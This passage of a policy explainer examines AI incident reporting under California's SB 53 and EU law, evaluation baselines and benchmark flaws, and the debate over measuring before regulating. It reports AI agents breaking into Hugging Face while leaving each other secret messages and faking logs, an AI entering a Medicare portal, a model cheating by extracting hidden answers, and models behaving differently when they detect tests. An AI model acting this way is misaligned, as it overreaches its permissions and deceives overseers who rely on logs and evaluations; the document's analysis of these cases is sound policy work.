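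The report can be very short. It must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the model was in internal use. The law does not require figures on how much the model was used, so the state could not calculate an incident rate from these reports.

Members of the public can also report incidents through a secure portal, described on the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of Cal OES, the state's emergency office. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. These summaries could give the state some information about unreleased models, but they cover potential harms rather than recording actual incidents.

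Outsiders cannot tell how well the system is working. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and the office's anonymised, aggregated annual summaries do not begin until 1 January 2027. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at a hearing in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". A first summary with no incidents could mean that none met the definition or that developers did not report them.

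According to Arnold and Llerena, New York and Illinois have passed laws with the same definition of a critical safety incident as SB 53. The laws will add places to send reports, but not kinds of event to report. SB 53 provides for a yearly review of several of its definitions, but not this one.

### The EU's duties and the OECD's format

The EU has separate reporting duties for AI systems and for the general-purpose models underneath them. Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that companies use in hiring, to report incidents that involve death, serious harm to health, serious property damage or violations of fundamental rights. Most of the Act's rules for high-risk systems do not yet apply.

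The duty that matters more for frontier developers is already in force. Companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Under a voluntary code of practice from 2025, which OpenAI signed, this means within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

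The European approach covers more than California's because a violation of rights or damage to property can count as a serious incident. But it still mostly concerns harm that has already happened, so a near miss that the developer contained would not normally meet the Act's definition.

The OECD's common reporting framework, published in 2025, lists 29 criteria for describing an incident, including the system involved, the kind of harm and who suffered it. It is voluntary, but governments can adopt it so that their records describe incidents in the same way and can be added together. SB 53's four items would fill in only a small part of the framework.

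### Did any law require a report about Hugging Face?

In July, soon after the Hugging Face intrusion became public, Arnold and Llerena checked it against the four definitions in SB 53. They ruled out all but the one on deception, because nobody had died or suffered physical injury and the financial damage was limited.

They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI. The agents might also have simply used every available means to solve their task, and it was unclear from public accounts whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The exception for tests probably did not apply, since OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking ability, not deception. It was hardest to show that the episode demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk".

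On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold". Later that month METR and Redwood Research, another research group, published their investigation. Mission Local reports that they found the agents had left secret messages for one another as well as faking log entries. This makes the case for deception considerably stronger than it looked in July, but it does not settle whether the risk of catastrophe had materially increased, so Snow's conclusion may still be right.

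The definition has a timing problem. A developer has 15 days to decide whether a report is due, but outside investigators did not publish important evidence on deception until late August. They could obtain that evidence only because OpenAI gave them access. The company limited the investigation to 18 days of activity, and the researchers agreed not to examine how effective its safeguards had been. Arnold and Llerena object that the law makes reporting depend on facts that a report should help to establish.

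Even if SB 53 had applied, the reporting deadline would have been uncertain. If OpenAI had discovered the incident on 21 July, the day the incident became public, it would have had until 5 August to report it. But Mission Local reports that OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May. The statute does not specify how much a developer must know before it has "discovered" an incident.

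The EU's position is less clear. The five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches seems to fit the facts well, and the report would have gone to the AI Office. But one of the models was unreleased, and the Act's duties apply to models that a company puts on the European market. OpenAI could have argued that its duty did not cover an internal test, at least for that model.

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation also sets a deadline, giving organisations 72 hours to notify a supervisory authority of a personal data breach. That duty would have fallen on Hugging Face, as the holder of any such data, not on OpenAI. KQED reported that in the days after the disclosure it was still unclear whether the agents had taken customer or partner data.

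State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both Californian bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He is defending his own vetoed bill, so his view deserves some caution. It is clearer that SB 53 did not produce the public account of what happened, which came from Hugging Face, OpenAI and the investigators whom OpenAI admitted. According to Mission Local, SB 53 also did not cover the unauthorised access to outside systems that Anthropic and Meta later disclosed, or an incident in May in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website.

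### The Medicare portal

In the other case from 2026, an AI system gained access in June to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of this on 10 September, between 72 and 101 days later.

A definition that requires death or bodily injury would miss a case in which a system only gained access to a portal, even if it had copied thousands of medical records. Under SB 53, the developer would have to report the case only if the model had also deceived the developer and shown a materially increased risk of catastrophe, or if the damage had reached the law's catastrophic scale. The EU's definition fits better, because a breach of medical privacy can violate fundamental rights, but a report under that law would go to Brussels.

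A report filed in California might not have reached the Australian government either. SB 53 allows the state to pass incident reports to its own legislature, governor and agencies and to the US federal government, but it does not mention foreign governments. A data protection law like the EU's would not have helped, because it relies on the organisation that holds the data to report an intrusion, and that organisation cannot report one it has not noticed.

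Requiring developers to tell an organisation when their model has entered its systems without permission would address this directly. SB 53 contains no such requirement. Developers could comply fairly easily, since they would only have to judge whether the model had permission, not whether the event was catastrophic. The organisation could then fix the vulnerability and warn the people affected while a regulator was still deciding how to classify the event.

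### Proposals for a wider duty

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California in August to strengthen SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it wanted the law to make developers watch models in training or testing for behaviour that could get past another organisation's defences and expose its private data. This description closely fits the Hugging Face incident and does not require an injury. But a duty to monitor would not by itself require developers to report what they find, and the wording would leave out a model that sabotaged its own developer's work.

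Arnold and Llerena would define reportable events by what the government could learn from them. They suggest including events that are unexpected, that indicate advanced abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or that reveal failures of safety and security. A company could reasonably object that it cannot know in advance what a regulator will find unexpected, so Arnold and Llerena want an agency to have the power to write more precise rules and revise them as it learns.

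A wider definition also brings in more trivial reports. The emergency office told Mission Local that the purpose of SB 53 is not to have AI companies report every security breach they are involved in. To keep the effort proportionate, Arnold and Llerena would require only a light report for many kinds of event and more demanding disclosures for the narrow categories in the present laws. A company could send a simple notice during an emergency and the details later. They would also let companies combine and anonymise some reports, so that a developer that looks hard for problems does not suffer for finding them.

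A panel of experts advising Newsom recommended in November that California expand incident reporting and cut the deadline for critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The shorter deadline alone would not have changed the Hugging Face case, because the state had decided that no report was due. It would help with incidents that clearly qualify, though the first reports would probably contain more guesses. SB 53 already allows developers to amend a report when they learn more.

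In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) likewise say that California will need to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They see the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy, and consider how incoming reports are sorted to be one of the early choices that will shape how California manages risk for years.

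The November recommendations also include a partial denominator for incident rates, although that may not be their purpose. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, an important use that the public never sees. The state could then compare incidents in that work with how much of it developers do.

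## Evaluation baselines

Incident records mostly cover what has already gone wrong, so developers and governments also test models before release. They often use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks and a method of scoring them. They also need a baseline to compare the score with. A threshold is the score, or the gap between the score and the baseline, at which action is required.

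Suppose a new model correctly answers 60% of the questions in a benchmark about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. Specialists working without AI score 45%, and the developer's previous model scored 58%. If the law requires extra safeguards for any model that beats the baseline by ten percentage points, the new model needs them when the baseline is the specialists' score but not when it is the previous model's. A legislature that sets a threshold without choosing a baseline therefore leaves much of the decision to whoever runs the test.

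### Three kinds of baseline

When a law refers to an ability, the natural baseline is what people can do unaided. SB 53, for example, refers to a model that gives expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, and nobody can apply that phrase without knowing what experts can do. Evaluators can also compare a model's users with unaided novices. Scale AI, which builds tests for AI, has published a chemistry benchmark called DualChem with the US government, and FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* explains "uplift" as the help a model gives beyond what the user already knows. Measuring uplift this way will tend to overstate the danger, because a novice who wanted to make a poison would at least use a search engine.

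Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to that of existing tools, such as search engines and textbooks. Evaluators can measure it by comparing people who have the model with people who have only those tools. This comparison helps show whether restricting a particular model would prevent any harm, which matters most for decisions to ban a model or delay its release. Some researchers want evidence of marginal risk before governments regulate at all.

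Deciding which tools count as existing is hard. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported in 2026 that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If those open-weight models count as existing tools, a new closed model may add little to the risk, however capable it is. The first developer to release a dangerous open model would then lower the marginal risk of other developers' models.

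A regulator that uses an earlier model as the baseline can ask whether the developer may rely on its last safety assessment or has to do a new one. METR used this reasoning for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It had already found that modest improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to pose risks from automated AI research or from models replicating themselves outside human control, and it judged the new model a "low-risk incremental improvement". This kind of comparison is cheap because evaluators don't have to recruit anyone.

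Small gains between releases can add up. If five releases in a row each do 20% better than the one before, none exceeds a 25% limit on the gain per release, but the fifth is about 2.5 times as good as the model that regulators first examined. Comparing each release with one fixed reference model would prevent this, as long as that model remains available. When METR (2026) revised its tests in January, it re-measured only 14 of 33 models, partly because some of the others were no longer available to the public.

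### A trial with 153 novices

The largest public trial of whether language models help novices in a biology laboratory used existing tools as its baseline. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. The participants worked alone in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, over 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and the internet. The other 76 could use only the internet, with all known AI tools blocked, including the AI summaries in search engines.

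The participants attempted five tasks that together modelled the laboratory work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had equipment and a list of materials but no instructions, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 with the internet only (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is:

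(4 ÷ 77) ÷ (5 ÷ 76) ≈ 0.79

The group with language models did slightly worse, but two more successes in that group would have reversed the order. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with language models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results from all five tasks. They estimated that access to language models makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes both no effect (1) and a doubling (2). They put the probability of some benefit at 85.5%. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance.

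Under a law against "substantial help", a regulator could treat the trial as fairly good evidence that these language models did not provide such help to novices like these if the legislature meant a tripling of the success rate on a typical task, but the trial leaves the question open if the legislature meant a doubling.

The number of people who finished may also be the wrong measure. People with language models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the language-model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they succeeded about six days earlier. People who get further in eight weeks might finish in sixteen, but the trial could not show whether they would.

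The trial was too small because the researchers had expected a much higher baseline. They had planned for 18.8% of the internet group to complete the core tasks, and a separate panel of subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12%. Only 6.6% did, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard sample-size formula, an 80% chance of detecting a doubled success rate would require about 250 people per group, more than three times as many as took part. Experts had also expected growing cells to be hard for beginners, but more than half of the internet group managed it. A government that relied on expert guesses instead of a measured baseline could make the same mistakes.

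These results also apply to models that are now old. Participants started with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and got GPT-5 only in the last weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures to estimate the worst that frontier models could do. The trial probably understates the danger in some ways, partly because participants were not allowed to study at home and had limited skill at questioning the models. It may also overstate how close a novice could get to a weapon, because the researchers supplied a working laboratory and simplified some of the tasks.

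### Human times for long tasks

For software work, the best-known human baseline is the time an expert needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports each model's time horizon, which is the task length, measured in human expert time, at which the model's predicted success rate falls to 50%. METR expects a model with a two-hour time horizon to succeed about half the time at tasks that take an expert two hours, though the model itself may need only a few minutes.

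To get the human times, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. The professionals average about five years of relevant experience but start each task without knowing the project. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks with what a new hire could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the code would probably be faster, so the same model would have a shorter time horizon if measured against that person.

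The baseline is thinnest for long tasks, which matter most for judging frontier models. METR's January revision has 228 tasks, and 31 of them take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. Measuring these times is hard because a single attempt can occupy a skilled person for days and may still fail. The upper end of the scale therefore depends mainly on informed guesses about human performance, the kind of guess that was wrong in the biology trial.

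METR's results also change with the choice of tasks. In the January revision, GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although the models had not changed. METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and to random variation, and most of the new estimates are within the old, wide margins of error.

In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

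| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

If a law imposed stricter duties at a time horizon of 40 hours, about a working week, GPT-5.6 Sol would be well below the threshold under METR's usual method and well above it under the other two. Each method is defensible. Cheating does not show that a model can do the task, but a model that can break into the scoring system has shown a different ability that a regulator might care about even more.

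METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still concluded, from OpenAI's benchmark scores and the long-term trend, that the model was not far ahead of others. METR used earlier and rival models as its baseline when the human baseline failed. That seems reasonable for a single release, but it would work badly if a model departed sharply from the trend. Several companies wrote safety thresholds before any test could reliably show whether a model had crossed them.

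### Faulty questions

A baseline is also only as reliable as its benchmark. SWE-bench Verified uses automated tests to check models' fixes for real software problems. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, or 27.6% of the benchmark. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. The audit also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems during training, which raises their scores.

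FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had similar trouble. The research organisation Epoch AI published a corrected version in June 2026 after addressing errors in 42% of the problems (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*).

A faulty question does less harm when people and models take the same test, because both can be marked wrong. Exposure to the test during training distorts the comparison more, since it helps only the model. A benchmark with either problem can still be useful, but an error rate of 16% is larger than many of the differences between competing models. Reaching a threshold of 85% on SWE-bench Verified would have depended partly on whether a model could guess what the faulty tests required.

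### Tests that wear out

If a government waits until evaluators have audited the benchmarks and measured the human baselines, the tests may be too easy by then. On Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest tier, the best model scored about 5% at the launch in July 2025. About 14 months later, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* A saturated test can no longer distinguish between leading models because they all score close to the maximum.

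The biology trial took almost eight months from its first session to publication, excluding planning. A trial large enough to detect a doubling could well take longer. A legislature that requested such a trial and waited for the results before writing a rule might be regulating models that few people still used.

A saturated test can still clearly show a regulator whether a model can do something at all, but a score near 100% doesn't show how much further the model can go. METR's software tasks have this limitation, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

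Human baselines also stay useful longer than model scores. The share of novices who can produce a virus with only a search engine probably won't change much in a year. Researchers could give a new group newer models and the same tasks, and reuse the 6.6% as a rough reference, though a fresh control group would be more reliable.

### The measurement trap

Scores can also rise without a matching change in what the test was meant to measure. In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco apply the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that once people know how they are being assessed, they start to pursue the measure and neglect its purpose. They compare this to Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that detected an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test ended.

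AI developers can inflate their benchmark scores without intending to deceive anyone. They compete on public benchmarks, so they train their models to do well on them, and sometimes the questions end up in the training data by accident. Part of a higher score then comes from familiarity with the test. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4's training data included questions from several standard benchmarks.

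Gasser and colleagues go further and argue that AI models adapt to a test while they are taking it, without human intervention. This seems too strong as a general description. Evaluators normally test a model whose parameters are fixed, so most adaptation has to wait for the developer's next round of training. But a model that recognises it is being tested can behave differently without any change to its parameters.

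Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) note in *EvalDetectBench* that frontier models can often tell when someone is evaluating them, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. They built a tool that measures how well a model detects tests and how easily models detect a particular benchmark. Agents can also learn a lot from their surroundings. In April 2026 the UK institute described an experiment with an agent inside a closed test environment on its research platform. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name and inferred who was operating it.

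Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes the best evidence that it does, which comes from an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. A model acted covertly more often when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about whether it was in a test, and less often when they introduced such reasoning. Ordinary testing could have led a developer to conclude that the model was more honest than it was.

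Those results come from particular models and one kind of misbehaviour, so evaluators cannot use them as a general correction to scores. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports eight experiments on 37 open models. It argues that "evaluation awareness" covers several different things and that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which one the researchers measured.

An evaluation can understate or overstate a model's risk. A model that behaves well because it has noticed the test will look safer than it is, and one that cheats may look more capable than it is. A human baseline doesn't correct for either error, because people in the control group have no reason to behave in the same way.

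### Secret, refreshed and independent tests

Evaluators already have partial remedies. They can keep the test questions secret so that nobody can train models on them, replace the questions before models master them, and have someone other than the developer run the test.

The US standards agency NIST started an AI evaluation programme in July 2026 that keeps its test data from developers, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that its first subject is image analysis in fields such as quantum science. The programme therefore won't help with weapons or cyberattacks for now. Scale's DualChem benchmark is closer to the risks that frontier laws address. Its 600 questions are also secret, and the best of about 30 frontier models answered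 roughly 67% correctly. That score doesn't measure how much a model would help a novice. To measure this, Scale would need to give the same problems to people with and without a model.

Keeping tests secret mainly prevents models from being trained on them. It does less to prevent evaluation awareness, since a model can recognise the style of a test it has never seen, and it does not stop cheating. The UK institute reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so evaluators have reason to read records of what a model did as well as its final score.

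New tasks need new baselines, which adds a hidden cost to replacing the questions. In January, METR expanded its set of long tasks from 14 to 31, but the number with measured human times fell from six to five. A regulator can fairly easily get a test that is either new or well measured, but getting one that is both takes much more money.

Gasser and colleagues accept that better tests are necessary, but expect each new one to decay as well. They would give every major evaluation framework an expiry date and let it lapse unless somebody confirms that it still measures what it should. Reviewers would look for warning signs such as sudden saturation, or benchmark gains with no matching improvement in real use. This is sensible, but somebody has to decide what happens if a test expires before a replacement is ready. If a legal duty depends on that test, the duty would lapse too unless the law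 provided for it to continue.

Independent testing helps most with a developer's temptation to choose a flattering baseline, but outside testers may depend on the company for access. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. METR says OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but it also says the public should not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

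### Who is writing the standards

Governments have begun to agree on how to run these tests. In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published draft guidance on choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. The announcement, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". The guidance is voluntary and covers only automated tests, not trials with human participants.

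Two weeks later, an international network of government bodies, including CAISI and its British counterpart, published a list of agreed practices and open questions (NIST, *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, 2026). The network met again in Seoul in July. A related NIST report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) offers statistical methods for calculating how uncertain a benchmark score is, which would make it harder to present a small gap between two models' scores as a real difference.

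In a 2026 blog post, the UK institute AISI explains that standard evaluations limit how much computation an agent may use, and that raising the limit changes both the agent's measured ability and how fast the frontier seems to move. Two evaluators with different limits could therefore use the same benchmark and human baseline and still disagree about whether a model had crossed a threshold. A law that names a test would have to specify the computation limit as well.

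American work on standards has become harder to follow. The government has renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It has no permanent head, receives $10 million a year and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Sayash Kapoor, a researcher quoted there, says there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world, even for tasks as simple as booking a flight. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August but did not release the document or its metrics. There are good reasons to keep test questions secret, but outsiders cannot check which baseline the government uses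 if the metrics are secret too.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that Britain spends about eight times as much on its institute, but that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models. In September the institute said nobody outside the US had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, and the White House had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. The following month the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* also quotes him acknowledging that a country that relies on other people's technology cannot assume such arrangements are permanent.

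## The argument for measuring first

Compute counts, incident records and evaluation baselines all have serious gaps, and governments could hold back new rules until the gaps are smaller. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. A rule without a reliable measure misses its target.
2. A wrong rule is costly and hard to undo.
3. The missing data will arrive if governments wait.
4. The harm that happens in the meantime is tolerable.

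The argument fails if any of these is badly wrong. If the data will never arrive, for instance, waiting for them means never regulating.

### Who makes the argument

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, makes a strong version of this argument in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024). He thinks governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand the marginal risks of AI compared with those of existing computer systems. He writes that research on those risks still consists mostly of open questions and hypotheticals. AI companies would still be regulated in the meantime, because the policies governments have built for computer systems over decades already apply to them.

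Casado defines marginal risk as a new class of risk that requires a fundamental shift in policy. This test is harder to meet than the evaluators' test, which is how much a model adds to the risk from existing tools. A model that doubled online fraud would add a lot of risk in the evaluators' sense, but Casado could reply that fraud is an old problem with its own laws. He also has a financial interest in the outcome. Fortune (2024) quotes him admitting that a venture capitalist "clearly" has a bias, and reports that he hopes academics and technologists will be the ones to inform policymakers.

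Newsom used similar reasoning to veto SB 1047, and he named work that might supply the missing evidence, including guidance from the US AI Safety Institute and risk analyses by California agencies. He objected strongly to this kind of bill, but not to AI regulation in general. In the month before the veto, he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known risks, and he called for "proactive guardrails" against catastrophe.

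Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not use forecasts that AI may cause human extinction to justify restricting its development. They still want governments to act, and in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* they call for policy to make reducing uncertainty a major goal.

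Bommasani and colleagues make an even narrower claim. In a 2024 statement, they call for a high standard of evidence only if policymakers pursue "highly committal" policy, a term they do not define. It would presumably cover a ban on releasing models but not a registry, since they suggest one as a way to improve transparency.

In July 2025 Bommasani and 19 other scholars published a follow-up in *Science* that asks governments to use policy to produce evidence. In Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), Bommasani explains that the aim is to avoid "being paralyzed by the lack of high-quality evidence". Under the paper's proposals, which governments could adopt without waiting, companies would disclose more about how they reduce risks. Governments would encourage outside testing before release, with published results and details of how much time and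 access the testers had. They would also protect independent researchers who test models in good faith.

Casper and colleagues still worry that others could use calls for evidence to stall, as tobacco and fossil fuel companies did. They point out that five of the 2024 statement's seventeen authors, including a vice president at Meta, had business interests that they did not disclose in it. These interests are a reason to check the argument carefully, but do not show that it is wrong.

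### Rules without a measure

SB 1047 illustrates how a rule can be both too narrow and too broad. Newsom feared it would miss dangerous small models and give the public a false sense of security, and he objected that it would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of large ones. Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there was "no solid evidence" behind the compute thresholds in American and European policy.

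Casper and colleagues reply that a crude measure can be good enough for a light duty such as registration. They argue that cost and compute may be the only workable way to select models until governments can evaluate risks well themselves. But a legislature may attach heavier duties to the same crude measure, as the EU has done with its 10^25 FLOP threshold.

The two sides disagree less about bans. Casper and colleagues accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. They mainly object to people who use the same reason to postpone process rules.

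Casado has since made a broader objection. The episode notes for *How Should AI Be Regulated*, a podcast from his firm, a16z, argue that rules on AI development are hard to define, easy to evade and likely to become obsolete, and that governments should regulate how people use AI instead. If he is right, better measurement would not help much, because rules on development would still go out of date. His objection is therefore a reason to regulate use instead of development, whether or not better data are available.

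### Undoing a wrong rule

The US government once tried to restrict encryption. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan recount how the government imposed export controls, proposed guaranteeing itself access to private communications, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released encryption software. Encryption later became essential to online banking and shopping.

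Kapoor and Narayanan also fear that restrictions on AI would escalate. Models that anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones, so a government trying to keep dangerous abilities out of circulation would have to restrict downloadable models too, and then perhaps paid access to closed ones. They ask supporters of such controls to say where they would stop.

The obvious objection is that courts and the executive branch eventually rolled back the encryption rules. Some AI rules have also been easy to undo. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 led to reporting requirements for large training runs, but President Trump revoked it about fifteen months later.

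But repealing a rule does not undo all its effects. A research group that abandoned an open model may not start again, and a company that never raised money will not come into existence after the repeal. The a16z podcast claims that regulatory uncertainty already discourages open releases and favours large companies over startups. Casado's firm invests in startups, so independent evidence would strengthen the claim.

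Some rules are much harder to undo than others. If a legislature repeals a duty to file reports, companies stop filing them and little else changes. The effects of a three-year ban on open releases could last much longer.

### Whether the data will arrive

Newsom was relying partly on the US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI, which has stopped publishing its research. A state that had postponed all its rules until the institute reported might still be waiting.

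California acted sooner. Newsom signed SB 53 a year after the veto, following the expert report he had commissioned. In that year, legislators made the duties lighter but did not find a better measure than training compute, which the new law still uses to select developers.

For catastrophic risks, waiting for direct evidence would also defeat the purpose of the rule. An essay in Transformer points out that ideally nobody will ever have direct evidence of an AI catastrophe, because one would have to happen first.

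Supporters of measuring first can reply that a government could act on indirect evidence, such as a worrying test result, without waiting for a disaster. Bommasani and colleagues propose an early warning system that combines laboratory tests with monitoring of real use, and a blueprint that matches possible findings to policy responses. Casper and colleagues find the plan too vague because nobody could tell when its milestones had been met, and they think existing work arguably meets some of them already. Without clear milestones, opponents of a rule can always ask for more evidence.

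### Harm in the meantime

Casado cites earlier false alarms as evidence that waiting is safe. He writes that many people thought OpenAI's GPT-2 was too dangerous to release, yet far more powerful models had been in use for years with little effect on security threats. He also saw no meaningful example of deepfakes (realistic fake media) skewing the 2024 US presidential election.

These are fair examples of exaggerated fears, but they concern models from 2024 and earlier. GPT-2 could not have broken into Hugging Face, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on its tenth. Those missions all used the same vehicle, but developers keep replacing their models, so a good record with one model is weaker evidence about the next.

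Delay also leaves the public relying on companies' promises. In a statement on the California State Senate website after the veto of SB 1047, Scott Wiener wrote that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public". He also rejected any suggestion that the bill was not based on empirical evidence.

Kapoor and Narayanan offer a better reply than pointing to the false alarms. Governments can make society more resilient without restricting AI companies, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA, rewarding people who report software flaws, and helping hospitals and schools test their defences. These measures would help even against threats unrelated to AI, and they would make waiting safer. But Kapoor and Narayanan call governments' record on resilience underwhelming, and say that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk. The harm would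 be easier to tolerate if governments had already taken these measures.

### How long is too long to wait?

A simple formula can show how these considerations trade off against one another. Let *q* be the probability that the risk is real, and *T* the number of years until the data settle the matter. If the risk is real, a rule prevents harm worth *h* each year, after subtracting the rule's own cost. If it is not real, the rule costs *c* each year for nothing, plus *K* for damage that nobody can fully undo. Acting now is better than waiting if:

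q × h × T > (1 − q) × (c × T + K)

The left side is the expected harm that the government prevents by acting early, and the right side is the expected cost of a rule that turns out to be unnecessary.

Suppose that *q* is 0.2, *h* is 10, *c* is 2 and *K* is 3, with the last three in billions of dollars. The left side is 2T and the right side is 0.8 × (2T + 3), or 1.6T + 2.4. The left side grows by 0.4 more each year, but the right side starts 2.4 higher because of the damage that cannot be undone. The two sides are equal after six years, so waiting is better unless the data take longer than six years.

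If *K* is only 0.5, acting starts 0.4 behind waiting and catches up in one year. If *K* is zero, acting is better no matter how soon the data arrive. So it matters a lot whether a government can undo a rule cleanly.

In general, the break-even wait is:

T = (1 − q) × K ÷ (q × h − (1 − q) × c)

If the denominator of this fraction is zero or negative, acting never catches up. With these values of *h* and *c*, that happens whenever *q* is one in six or less.

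| Probability that the risk is real | Break-even wait if K = 3 | Break-even wait if K = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | None: waiting is always better | None: waiting is always better |
| 20% | 6 years | 1 year |
| 25% | 2 years and 3 months | About 4½ months |
| 40% | About 8 months | About 6 weeks |

Two people who agreed about everything except whether the risk was 15% or 25% likely could therefore reach opposite conclusions about a three-year wait.

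### Nobody knows the probability

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can estimate *q* for human extinction well enough to use it this way. Insurers can predict a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but there are no similar cases for extinction by AI. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids because they understand the physics and have seen thousands of small impacts. No comparable theory exists for AI, so forecasters have to rely on judgement, and their estimates differ enormously.

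In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, AI experts and people with strong forecasting records spent months trying to persuade one another. Afterward, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median forecaster gave 0.38%.

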